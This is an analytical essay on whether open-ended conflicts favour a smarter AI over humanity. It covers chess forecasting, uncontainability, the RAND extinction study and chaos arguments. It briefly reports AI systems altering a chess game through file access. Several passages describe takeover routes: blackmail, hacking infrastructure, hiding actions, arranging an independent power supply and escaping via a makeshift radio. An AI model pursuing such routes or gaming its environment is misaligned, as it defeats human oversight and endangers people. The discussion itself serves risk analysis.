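# Open action spaces and rule-breaking in conflict with a smarter agent

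## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In a conflict, a side's action space is the set of all actions available to it. The rules of chess fix that set, and the first player has twenty legal opening moves. No rules fix the set in a war, so neither side can list everything the other might do, and the side that is better at finding effective actions may find some that its opponent never thought of. Such an action space is called open. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how openness affects forecasts of the winner.

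A novice playing against Stockfish, a free chess program, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move. Stockfish's developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 rating points over version 18. The game has high outcome predictability, which is how confidently an observer can say in advance who will win, whether or not they can foresee the moves.

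In chess, moves are much harder to predict than results. The Elo rating system converts a rating lead of *d* points into an expected share of the points in a match, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting half. A lead of 50 points gives an expected share of 57%, as *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of players on the website Lichess, explains. By the same formula, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 800 gives 99%. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a model built to play like a human, whose top prediction matched the human's move 55.7% of the time. At that rate, if the misses were independent, the chance of predicting forty moves in a row would be about one in fifteen billion.

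Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave the puzzle its usual form in two blog posts of October 2008. *Expected Creative Surprises* describes a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". *Belief in Intelligence*, published a day later, asks what a weak player can mean by calling Garry Kasparov better than some lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. The weak player would guess the same move for either man in any position, so believing that Kasparov is better does not change which moves the weak player predicts. It does lead the weak player to expect the game to end in a winning position for Kasparov.

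Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, might make next. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer now has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should still expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. This is because the probabilities for single moves leave out the observer's belief that Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest. For the same reason, a surprising move from Deep Blue is bad news for the observer. Deep Blue rated that move above all the ones that looked better to the observer, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

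In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tried to prove that no one can predict every decision of a system smarter than themselves. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise. As Yampolskiy grants, the argument rules out only complete and consistent prediction. It also fails in a game so simple that both players already know the best move.

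A player can also be hard to predict without being strong. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used chess engines to predict the moves of human players. The engines did poorly, although they would have beaten nearly all of those players.

### What the forecast rests on

An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but nobody knows when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The temperature stays steady because the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep it there. The reader did not mention that this prediction fails when the heater is too small to keep the room warm in a hard frost.

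The chess forecast works only if the observer knows what the opponent wants. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but confidently predicts the arrival, because the visitor knows that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. If a grandmaster decides to let a child win, the usual forecast of a grandmaster victory is wrong, even though the grandmaster is as skilled as before.

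The observer also has to know which player is more skilled. For Kasparov, a long record of games shows this. Without such a record, people can badly misjudge the gap, as Mr. Humman does in Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. He reasons that the most important lessons in chess come first and further practice adds little, so he concludes that a player who is in fact far better than him is only slightly better. He puts his chance of beating this player at 40%. A young woman then offers to bet at three to one. At those odds, the Kelly criterion (a standard formula for sizing bets) tells anyone who really believes the 40% estimate to stake a fifth of their money.

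Finally, skill has to decide the result. Tic-tac-toe involves no chance, but two competent players always draw, so extra intelligence gives neither an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a beginner often beats a veteran. Luck, in the sense of influences on the outcome that neither side can foresee or control, does not require dice. A problem that is too hard for everyone also leaves the result to luck. In a game described in *Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018), one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of π at that place. The answer is fixed, but the second player can only guess it.

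Gilbert and Wells propose measuring skill by how much of the uncertainty about a player's result disappears when one learns who the player is, given a population of players matched at random. They define the returns to skill as *S* = *I*(*O*, *A*)/*H*(*O*), where *H*(*O*) is the entropy of the outcome (the uncertainty before one knows the player) and *I*(*O*, *A*) is the information that the player's identity carries about the outcome. Luck is the remainder, 1 − *S*. Chess scores high on skill. In their illustration, a player rated 1300 has about a 20% chance of beating a random opponent, and a player rated 2000 has about a 95% chance.

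Poker ranks much lower. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports a finding by Öchsler, Dürsch and Lambrecht that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided 75% of games. A player who would win every game of ordinary chess would win 62.5% of games in that version. Such an edge is decisive over thousands of hands, but opponents in a war rarely get that many repetitions.

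### What changes without a rulebook

Nobody can list every possible action in a conflict outside a game. A chess novice can at least name every legal reply, even if they judge those replies badly, but military planners can list only the attacks they have thought of and cannot check whether the list is complete.

The contest also has no agreed start or end. The philosopher James Carse distinguished "finite" games, which have definite rules, beginnings and ends, from "infinite" games, which people play without any final win. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Lawful Creativity* doubted that it makes sense to speak of optimising in an infinite game. Conflicts between states or species fall somewhere between the two. One side may prepare for years before the other notices the conflict, and a side that has lost by every visible measure may carry on. The forecast is also vaguer than in chess,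 because "humanity wins" doesn't describe a definite set of outcomes in the way that "Kasparov wins" describes a definite class of positions.

If a chess player moves a rook diagonally, the arbiter has the rook put back. War has no referee who can reverse an illegal move. Courts sometimes punish people who break the laws of war, but a conviction years later does not undo the attack.

As a result, all three assumptions behind the chess forecast become weaker. The opponent's goal may be unknown. A rating from one kind of contest may not apply to another, and an unprecedented conflict has no record from which to estimate the gap in skill. The hardest assumption to judge is that skill decides the outcome, because nobody has measured how much skill improves the chances of winning conflicts in general.

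### Three kinds of surprise

"Surprise" covers several different events in such a conflict, and they put different demands on the side that causes them.

An *unexpected choice* is an action that the other side knew was available but did not expect. Stockfish can surprise a novice only in this way, because the novice could have identified the move as legal beforehand but did not see what it was good for.

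A *rule breach* is an action that the victim had ruled out because they relied on a law, treaty, custom or design limit to prevent it. The victim may fully understand the action and may even have considered and dismissed it. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can be sure a chess program will not reach out and upset the board, but could not be so sure of a human opponent. Upsetting a board takes no talent, so the less intelligent side can also breach rules if it is willing.

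An *unknown mechanism* is an action that works through causes the other side does not understand. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its rooms. Its members would understand why running cold river water over the walls would help, but they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they do not know the physics that makes it work. A warning does not help much against such an action, because the victim could examine the plan and see no threat in it. Yudkowsky calls an agent that can win in this way strongly uncontainable. "Uncontainable" means that another mind cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies.

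The borders between the three groups are not always sharp. A note published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, objects to the idea that real creativity adds new dimensions to the space of options while lesser kinds recombine old ones. It argues that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, found new openings in go, each a series of legal moves, and that if these were mere recombination, most human invention would be too. An unexpected choice can thus be as original as anything in the other two groups. But it doesn't change the list of possible actions, and the opponent can study the board afterwards and learn.

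An *unconsidered action* is one that a side can take and its opponent has not thought of. It may break a rule or use an unknown mechanism. A legal chess move hardly qualifies, since a novice can list it.

### Rich domains and the two rival claims

Yudkowsky calls a setting that allows all three kinds of surprise a "rich domain". A domain is rich relative to a given intelligence if it is too large and irregular for that intelligence to search for all the best strategies, and if what is known about how it works does not set firm limits on what can happen in it.

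Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. An adult can search it completely and knows that a perfect opponent can do no better than draw. Chess meets the condition about search, but its rules still guarantee some limits on any player, however intelligent. A bishop that starts on a light square can never attack a dark one, and a lone king can never give checkmate. The real world meets both conditions. People cannot search it, and they know too little about physics, computers and especially one another to prove that a given thing cannot be done. Yudkowsky's rough ordering ranks tic-tac-toe between physical players as richer than go considered as pure logic, because physical players can do things to each other.

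*Real is rich* says that nearly all of life is rich in this sense, and points out that even a chess game in a real room can be won by bribing the opponent. Its more modest working version of the claim is that a superintelligence with any complicated options has at least a one-in-three probability of being uncontainable from a human point of view. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer by the volunteer project AISafety.info, predicts that any real conflict between AI and humans will take place in a rich domain.

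Some writers apply the chess forecast to such conflicts. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the smarter an AI steering the real world is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. Like the chess forecast, this argument relies on a goal and a gap in skill. It also assumes that skill decides the outcome, and the two rival claims differ on whether that is true.

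The first claim is that openness makes the smarter side's victory more certain, because the side that is better at finding effective actions gains more when there are more of them to find. The second is that openness makes the winner unpredictable, because luck, chaotic chains of events and actions that either side might stumble on matter more in a contest without fixed rules.

Both camps accept that the moves can't be predicted, but they disagree about whether the outcome can be. In Gilbert and Wells's terms, the question is whether the returns to skill rise or fall as the set of possible actions grows. The π game and chess are both far too large for a human to work through, but they support opposite answers, so size alone cannot settle the question. Much depends on whether the smarter side can tell good actions from bad ones in the larger space or has to guess like everyone else.

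### Two meanings of "stronger"

Outside chess, the "stronger" side may be the smarter one, which is better at finding and choosing effective actions, or the better-resourced one, which has more people, weapons, money or territory. In chess, the stronger player can only be the smarter one, because both players begin with the same sixteen pieces.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* suggested a test for telling intelligence from wealth. An agent that moves to a new environment keeps its intelligence but may lose its wealth. The distinction is less clear when an agent uses outside things to help it think, and much less clear for software that can't think at all without rented computers.

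Nottingham's *The trouble with making predictions* gives a simple model of how intelligence and resources combine. An agent's resources determine which plans it can carry out. The agent generates some of these plans, estimates the probability that each will bring about the result it wants, and picks the one with the highest estimate. More intelligence brings its choice closer to the best plan available, and more resources give it more plans to choose from. An agent with very few resources may therefore find its best plan and still probably fail, unless one of its plans is a way to get more resources.

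In chess at odds, one player starts with pieces missing, which sets skill against material. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, argues that even play beyond all human ability cannot make up for a missing queen. This is too strong as a general claim, because the result also depends on who has the extra queen, and a beginner will usually squander it against a master.

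An AI in conflict with humanity might well begin as the smarter side but have fewer resources. It would have no army or territory, and it would run on machines that people own and can switch off. Historical evidence about intelligence therefore needs to be separated from evidence about resources. When a state with more soldiers and more money loses a war, the result counts against forecasts based on resources, but it doesn't show whether the winner was smarter, luckier or more willing to go on fighting.

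## The argument that openness favours the smarter side

Two people playing chess in a real room can do far more than move the pieces. Yudkowsky's list of possibilities starts with mild ones, such as choosing the move most likely to fool this particular opponent, annoying them until they lose concentration, or offering candy or future wins in return for a loss. It also includes bribing the referees, switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking, sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated, and drugging or shooting the opponent. Near the end of the list, a program makes some badly designed circuits behave as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter program on the internet, which rearranges the world to look as if the first program had won. Yudkowsky ends by noting that whoever wanted the win had a purpose, and there may be a way to achieve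 it without chess.

Most of these actions take little intelligence. A novice can carry candy or a gun as easily as a grandmaster can, and AI systems have altered a chess game using only access to its files. The novice had practically no chance on the board, so the first effect of breaking the rules is to give the novice one. Only some of the actions favour the cleverer player. Fooling a particular opponent takes insight into that person, and turning a circuit into a radio takes knowledge of electronics that few people have. Nobody can list all the ways to win a real game, but that alone doesn't show that the smarter side gains from this openness.

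### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Skill decides little in a very small action space such as that of tic-tac-toe.
2. Skill decides much more in chess, which is too large for anyone to search completely.
3. The real world offers far more actions than chess does.
4. The smarter side searches those actions better than its opponent.
5. Its advantage is therefore larger in the world than in chess, and its victory more certain.

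Yudkowsky is more cautious about the link, and writes only that richer domains seem likely, in some sense, to make an agent harder to contain. An agent can also be hard to contain without being likely to win. It may surprise people by searching a part of the action space that they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

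Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument with full confidence in chapter 6 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call predicting how an AI would defeat humanity a "hard call" and predicting that it would win an "easy call". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that even an AI without a body could do physical harm by paying people to act for it, blackmailing them with stolen secrets, breaking into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually controlling robots. Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, had already come to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money to hire a server.

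The forecast also covers an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work around the clock. Many tireless copies amount to a large workforce. The AI is then becoming the better-resourced side, so its victory would not show that cleverness alone wins in an open action space.

### Strategies that an opponent could not recognise

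The claim that the smarter side searches better rests mainly on cognitive uncontainability, the inability of one mind to hold all of another's possible strategies. Uncontainability depends on the domain. For example, anyone can contain a perfect tic-tac-toe player if the player is confined to the game and has no real opponent to manipulate.

The strong form adds a gap in knowledge, like the one that kept the medieval household from recognising an air conditioner. In a second version of that example, someone from the tenth century happens to imagine the machine's exact blueprint. They would still have no reason to expect it to cool anything, however fast they could think, because they don't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

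An agent is strongly uncontainable for a person in a given domain if that person can hear its exact strategy and still not expect it to work until they learn further facts. An opponent who is merely hard to predict does not pass this test, because a defender who captures the plan can see the danger in it.

Yudkowsky offers two kinds of evidence that people face such opponents in principle. The first is that some domains are complicated and partly unknown, above all human psychology, where discoveries of ways to exploit people have often been surprising. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

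However, people in the two centuries had the same kind of brain. They were separated by a thousand years of accumulated experiments, tools and trade, so the example shows how much such knowledge is worth. Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* considers whether a more intelligent agent could quickly build up a comparable lead. Mr. Humman insists that a machine would need as many experiments as people do, all carried out by people. Tessa, the young woman who offered him the bet, answers that many inventions came a decade or more after they first became possible, so a better thinker could have made them sooner. She adds that biologists once needed painstaking X-ray work to find a protein's shape, whereas the program AlphaFold 3 now predicts it immediately. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, so the example also partly supports Humman.

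### How a much better player errs

Yudkowsky's other tool is relative efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict, though it can still be wrong in ways the observer can't predict.

An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict whether its estimates are too high or too low. If *x* is the true value and *a* is the agent's estimate, the observer's expectation of *x* − *a* is zero, whatever else the observer knows. An agent is instrumentally efficient if, by its own preferences, its strategy does at least as well as the best one the observer can think of.

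*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the first part with very advanced aliens who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will be wrong, but a human should not expect it to be 10% too low because the aliens forgot how light hydrogen is, since they would have thought of any such consideration too. Most people already think about share prices this way. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because Super Mario is a good game should consider whether the sellers also know about the game.

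When the chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur looks for what they have missed. This response makes sense only when the gap in skill is large. Against a moderately better player, an amateur will usually lose but will sometimes correctly spot a blunder.

In a conflict, efficiency sets a lower limit on how well an opponent will do. If a defender can think of a plan that would defeat their own side, an efficient attacker will have found that plan or a better one. People should therefore not count on an opponent to behave like a film villain and choose a worse plan than they could devise themselves. The website's example is Ultron, a film AI that tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. When the site's writers asked GPT-4o in December 2024 whether Ultron could have chosen better, it gave a long list of more effective methods.

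However, Arbital acknowledges that nobody has met an instrumentally efficient agent outside narrow domains. Corporations employ thousands of people and still make mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a bad choice. Share prices are the best example of epistemic efficiency, and even they have lapses. The website's writers mention friends who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect the market. The lockdowns had little precedent, as would a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI.

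A player can dominate chess without being efficient. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, then presents a position that beginners can judge better than the engine. White has extra pieces but can't use them because the position is blocked, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish judged White to be clearly winning until its search could reach the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. One commenter explained that such positions are rare, and that fixing the fault had historically not added enough strength to justify the extra code.

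The forecast that Stockfish beats people holds despite this flaw, so the argument for the smarter side doesn't need efficiency in the strict sense. But every ordinary chess game starts from the same position, which helps keep blocked positions rare. In an open action space, the weaker side has more freedom to steer the conflict towards a weakness it has found.

### Whether more options help

Skill matters more in chess than in tic-tac-toe, but two games are too few to establish a trend. Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing, yet skill affects the outcome less than it does in chess.

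The world allows more actions than any of these games, even though physics rules some out for everyone. No agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Yudkowsky also sees weak evidence against faster-than-light travel in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no aliens have visited if the universe is so large and old. An AI would have to respect such limits, and *We'd Lose*, the page for chapter 6 on the book's website, lists this among the objections that the chapter answers. But these limits give people little protection. The rules of chess keep a light-squared bishop off the dark squares, whereas an attacker can get at a power station by bribing an engineer or breaking into a computer, neither of which violates a law of nature.

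However, extra actions do not necessarily favour the smarter side. Suppose it wins a closed game with probability *p*. In the open game, the new actions decide a share *q* of contests, and the smarter side wins those with probability *r*. Its chance of winning is then (1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*, which is higher than before only if *r* is greater than *p*. In chess between very unequal players, *p* might be 0.99. If 30% of games are decided by something like who draws a gun first, and both players are equally quick, the better player's chance falls to about 84%. In a closed game where skill makes no difference, *p* is 0.5. If new actions decide 30% of contests and the smarter side wins 90% of those, its chance rises to 62%.

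Chess gives weak support to the argument that openness makes the smarter side's victory more certain, because a grandmaster already beats a novice almost every time. The argument is much stronger for contests in which a narrow set of actions limits the advantage of skill.

In game theory, when one side's gain is the other's loss, giving a player an extra action cannot lower the payoff that player can guarantee, because the player can ignore it, and giving the opponent an extra action cannot raise that payoff. Openness gives extra actions to both sides, so it can move the payoff either way. This assumes that both sides know their actions and choose perfectly. Yudkowsky's argument is about sides that do neither, so the case for the smarter side must rest on how much better it searches for good actions.

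A larger action space is harder for everyone to search. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the concern that extra intelligence brings limited benefit past a certain point, because the number of possibilities to evaluate grows exponentially. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so a player who examined every line would need about a thousand times more computation to look two moves further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. With a thousand options at every step, the same extra computation would extend the search by only one step. Chaos also limits foresight, because it makes small prediction errors grow over time.

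Strong players do not search this way. Grandmasters and engines discard most lines at once, and their strength lies largely in discarding the right ones. A smarter side that could do this in war or politics would gain from every increase in the size of the action space, but one that learned its judgement in a narrower setting might not. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, the visiting chess master, Mr. Assi, counters Yudkowsky's conclusion when he tells Humman that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that in this smaller universe one player can simply be better than another. Assi is certain that Humman knows many things outside chess that Assi does not. By this reasoning, complete superiority becomes harder to achieve as the domain widens.

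Tessa later answers that a superintelligence could read all of science in an hour and share what it learned with a thousand copies of itself, which would make it better across the full range of actions available on Earth. That may be right, but this advantage would come from being a particular kind of mind and doesn't follow from the size of the action space.

A reader of the *Tale* raised a related difficulty. Styles of play can form circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Researchers at DeepMind have compared real games to spinning tops, in that these circles are largest well below the highest level of skill and shrink near perfect play. Because chess is finite and one player's gain is the other's loss, it also provably has a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proof doesn't cover wars, which are not finite games in this sense and often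 leave both sides worse off.

### The weaker side's options

People can break rules too, and many of their options in a conflict with an AI depend more on ownership than on ingenuity. They can cut the power, seize the machines or bomb the building. One reader of the *Tale* described a young colleague who said he would just pull the plug. The reader replied that a superintelligence would have thought of this and arranged its own power supply.

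The first half of that reply follows from instrumental efficiency, since an efficient agent overlooks nothing its opponent can think of. The second half does not follow, because an agent can foresee a threat and still have no answer to it. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment in which a player rated around 1100 had extra material against Stockfish and did much better than one reader had forecast. Stockfish could calculate the threats far better than the player could, but it still sometimes lost.

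This reader had put the human's chances with an extra queen at 1%. He said he was wrong because he had pictured the player's normal game and forgotten that a person would adapt to the new situation. The change to the starting position was small, but the weaker player adjusted to it, while the stronger engine, which had never trained on such positions, relied on skills learned elsewhere. A more general AI might adjust better than either.

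An attacker that nobody suspects can also wait until it has its own power supply before it does anything hostile. Cutting its power before then is a strong option only for people who know that a conflict has begun, and people are unlikely to bomb a data centre that their own economy depends on while nothing seems wrong.

### Testing a claim about unnamed moves

If a critic shows that one attack would fail, a proponent can always reply that a smarter opponent would find another, and no finite list of defences can refute this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, raise this kind of objection against Yudkowsky and Soares. Their main target is the theory of what AIs will want in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences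 and none about earlier systems. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which fits the evidence, as almost any other suspicion would.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI will jump from harmless to unbeatable. They place Microsoft between those extremes, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through this middle range too, and that people will be able to observe problems and correct them. If they are right, claims about power can be partly tested as well, because people could see what kinds of action AIs find once they are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evidence from weaker systems cannot settle the matter, because people can test safety methods only while an AI is unable to kill them, and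 the methods must then work the first time on an AI that can.

Earlier arguments about the same charge were about what "unfalsifiable" means. One defender of the pessimists held that whether a view is unfalsifiable always depends on which rival view it is compared with. If two people expect the same events up to the final conflict, neither can refute the other before it happens, so an optimist's prediction that AI will become powerful and harmless is no easier to test than the pessimists' prediction. A critic replied that some theories are untestable whatever their rivals predict, because they allow every outcome.

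The claim that the smarter side wins is falsifiable, since it would be false if the less intelligent side won, at least when the gap is large. But it is hard to test because nobody can stage the conflict and survive to record the result. Another participant in the debate suggested that great confidence in a claim of this kind should arouse suspicion, which seems fair. A forecast of who will win a chess game also leaves the moves unspecified, but people are rightly confident in it because thousands of games have tested such forecasts.

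### Named routes in the RAND study

Three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, took the opposite approach and examined particular routes to extinction. Michael Vermeer describes their 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would try.

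They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and widely spread. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. They judged that changing the climate could threaten extinction and said this might falsify their hypothesis, although it was unclear what an AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes that wiping out humanity would be very hard but not impossible.

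The team also identified four things an AI would need to do: aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

Such a study can show that a named route has limits no amount of intelligence will remove. The world has some 12,000 nuclear warheads, for example, and an attacker who launched them all would have no more than that, however intelligent it was. The study also shows defenders which risks to work on, and Vermeer recommends cutting the number of warheads and improving the monitoring of pandemics. But adding up the results for each route doesn't give the total risk, because routes can be combined. Three routes can combine in four further ways, and the RAND study accepts that a capable attacker might use several methods together. The results also set no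 limits on routes that aren't on the list. A tenth-century scholar could have correctly assessed every known way of cooling a house and still wrongly concluded that no house in a hot country could be cool at noon.

Some of the four requirements also apply to methods outside the list they were drawn from. Any AI that killed everyone and meant to carry on afterwards would have to run without human engineers, whether or not anyone had thought of its method. The requirement that it aim at extinction is less secure, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

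### The reply to the demand for a route

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the researchers gave no reason why a future AI would keep to the three routes they considered, and that they had tried to predict what a mind far smarter than their own would do.

The Observatory also thought that RAND had set the bar too high, since an attacker can win without killing everyone. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise counts loss of control as one of the two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts,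 alongside people using AI as a weapon. The Dutch, however, surrendered to an army already inside their country. Rotterdam shows how few deaths a better-resourced side may need to inflict, but an AI would first have to acquire the means to make its threats believable.

One commenter on the reply was unpersuaded. He wrote that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and suggested that a critic of RAND should therefore begin by naming a strategy the study had missed.

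People who argue from unnamed moves think it is a mistake to ask for a specific route as evidence. They argue that any route a human can name is a lower limit on what a smarter opponent would find, and that defenders who learn of it will block only that route. The If Anyone Builds It website bases its case on the forecast that Stockfish would beat a novice. The novice would be wrong to doubt this until someone showed them the winning moves.

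This is a good answer to the demand for a route, but the argument still needs another kind of evidence. A novice can expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play because Stockfish has a record of winning. Outside games, people usually rely on analogies such as the air conditioner or the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which the winners also had knowledge and tools that their societies had built up over centuries. A series of smaller contests would come closer to such a record if the two sides had similar resources and the defenders first blocked every route they could name. If more capable attackers still kept winning by routes nobody had listed, the results would support the appeal to unnamed moves.

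## The argument that openness makes the winner hard to predict

Some critics of the chess forecast doubt that the world always contains a winning move for the smarter side to find. Wars, economies and elections are full of unforeseeable accidents, and the side with the armies usually starts well ahead. Critics have concluded from this both that intelligence gives little advantage in an open action space and that nobody can predict who will win, but either claim can be true without the other. In a tug-of-war between adults and six-year-olds, for example, the winner is obvious even though intelligence hardly matters.

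### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You can't predict a game of pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing among three round disks. The disks form a triangle near the top of the table, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The ball moves at a constant speed on a flat, frictionless table and bounces perfectly, so predicting its path takes only simple geometry.

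Each disk has radius *R*, and the shortest gap between two disks is *L*. A ball whose path would pass the centre of a disk at a distance *b* strikes the disk at an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. A small error *db* in the path changes this angle by *dθ* = *db*/(*R* cos *θ*). Bouncing doubles the change, so the real path and the predicted one leave the disk at an angle of 2*dθ* to each other. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are at least 2*L* *dθ* apart. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, the new error is at least 2*L*/*R* times the old one.

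With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, each bounce makes the error at least five times larger. An atom is about 10^(−10) metres wide, and 5^12 is about 2.4 × 10^8, so an error the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre may miss it completely.

More intelligence does not help, because the player already knows the rules of motion and lacks only a perfect measurement of where the ball starts. Better instruments help very little, since improving the aim a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces to the forecast. Heninger also appeals to quantum uncertainty. The quantum limit for an object as heavy as a pinball is far smaller than the width of an atom, but even reaching it would add only about ten more bounces.

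The weather behaves similarly. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, atmospheric simulations are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. The two researchers suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for the same reason. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances. If it does, people would be harder for an AI to manipulate, because the AI could not always predict how they would respond to what it told them.

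However, chaos rarely makes everything about the future unpredictable. We can predict that January in Stockholm will be colder than July, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a given day next January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. They add that more complicated systems may lack this regularity, because their averages drift unpredictably or because a tiny difference at the start sends them into a different long-run pattern. A war between evenly matched sides might be like this, with a small early accident deciding who wins, but the winner might be easier to predict when the sides are very unequal.

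### Steering without a forecast

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table, rather than trying to predict twelve bounces. Heninger himself describes this strategy and concludes that chaos limits skill, though players can work around the limit by keeping the ball where it is predictable. The writer Gwern replied that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, limited mainly by their own fatigue. If so, the limit on predicting the ball hardly restricts how high they can score.

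*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* extends this reply to planning in general. People make plans that work in a world full of chaotic systems, so an argument that chaos defeats planning would also prove that humans cannot plan. Chaos would protect humanity from a smarter opponent only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth using. Anyone who expects science to keep advancing will find that hard to believe.

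Steering also takes less foresight than forecasting does. Someone balancing a broom on a fingertip can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but they can see it start to lean and move their hand. A comment under Heninger's post gives examples from engineering. Fusion reactors use very fast but not especially sophisticated control systems to hold plasma that would otherwise disperse within milliseconds. A pendulum will stand upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. A robot hand wins at rock-paper-scissors by using a high-speed camera to see which shape the human is making. The commenter concludes that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another.

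In all these cases, the controller can reach the thing it controls, gets information about it almost immediately, and has enough force to correct it. A pinball player who may only press the flipper buttons can't affect the ball while it is among the disks. Whether an AI in a conflict would meet these conditions depends on the setting. Inside a computer network it had broken into, it could respond to a defender's every step within milliseconds. In a ground war, it would wait hours for some reports and months for new equipment, however fast it could think. An opponent, unlike a broom, would also look for moves that the AI couldn't correct in time, and might start by destroying its cameras.

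Breaking the rules can remove the need to deal with chaos. The commenter lists nine ways to get a high pinball score without playing well, such as guiding the ball with a magnet, opening the back of the machine to switch on its operator mode, and gluing false numbers over the display. Calculations about bouncing balls do not rule out any of these. The list is good evidence that chaos does not limit the score in an open action space, but weaker evidence that the smarter player would score higher, because some of the methods, such as using a magnet, take little intelligence.

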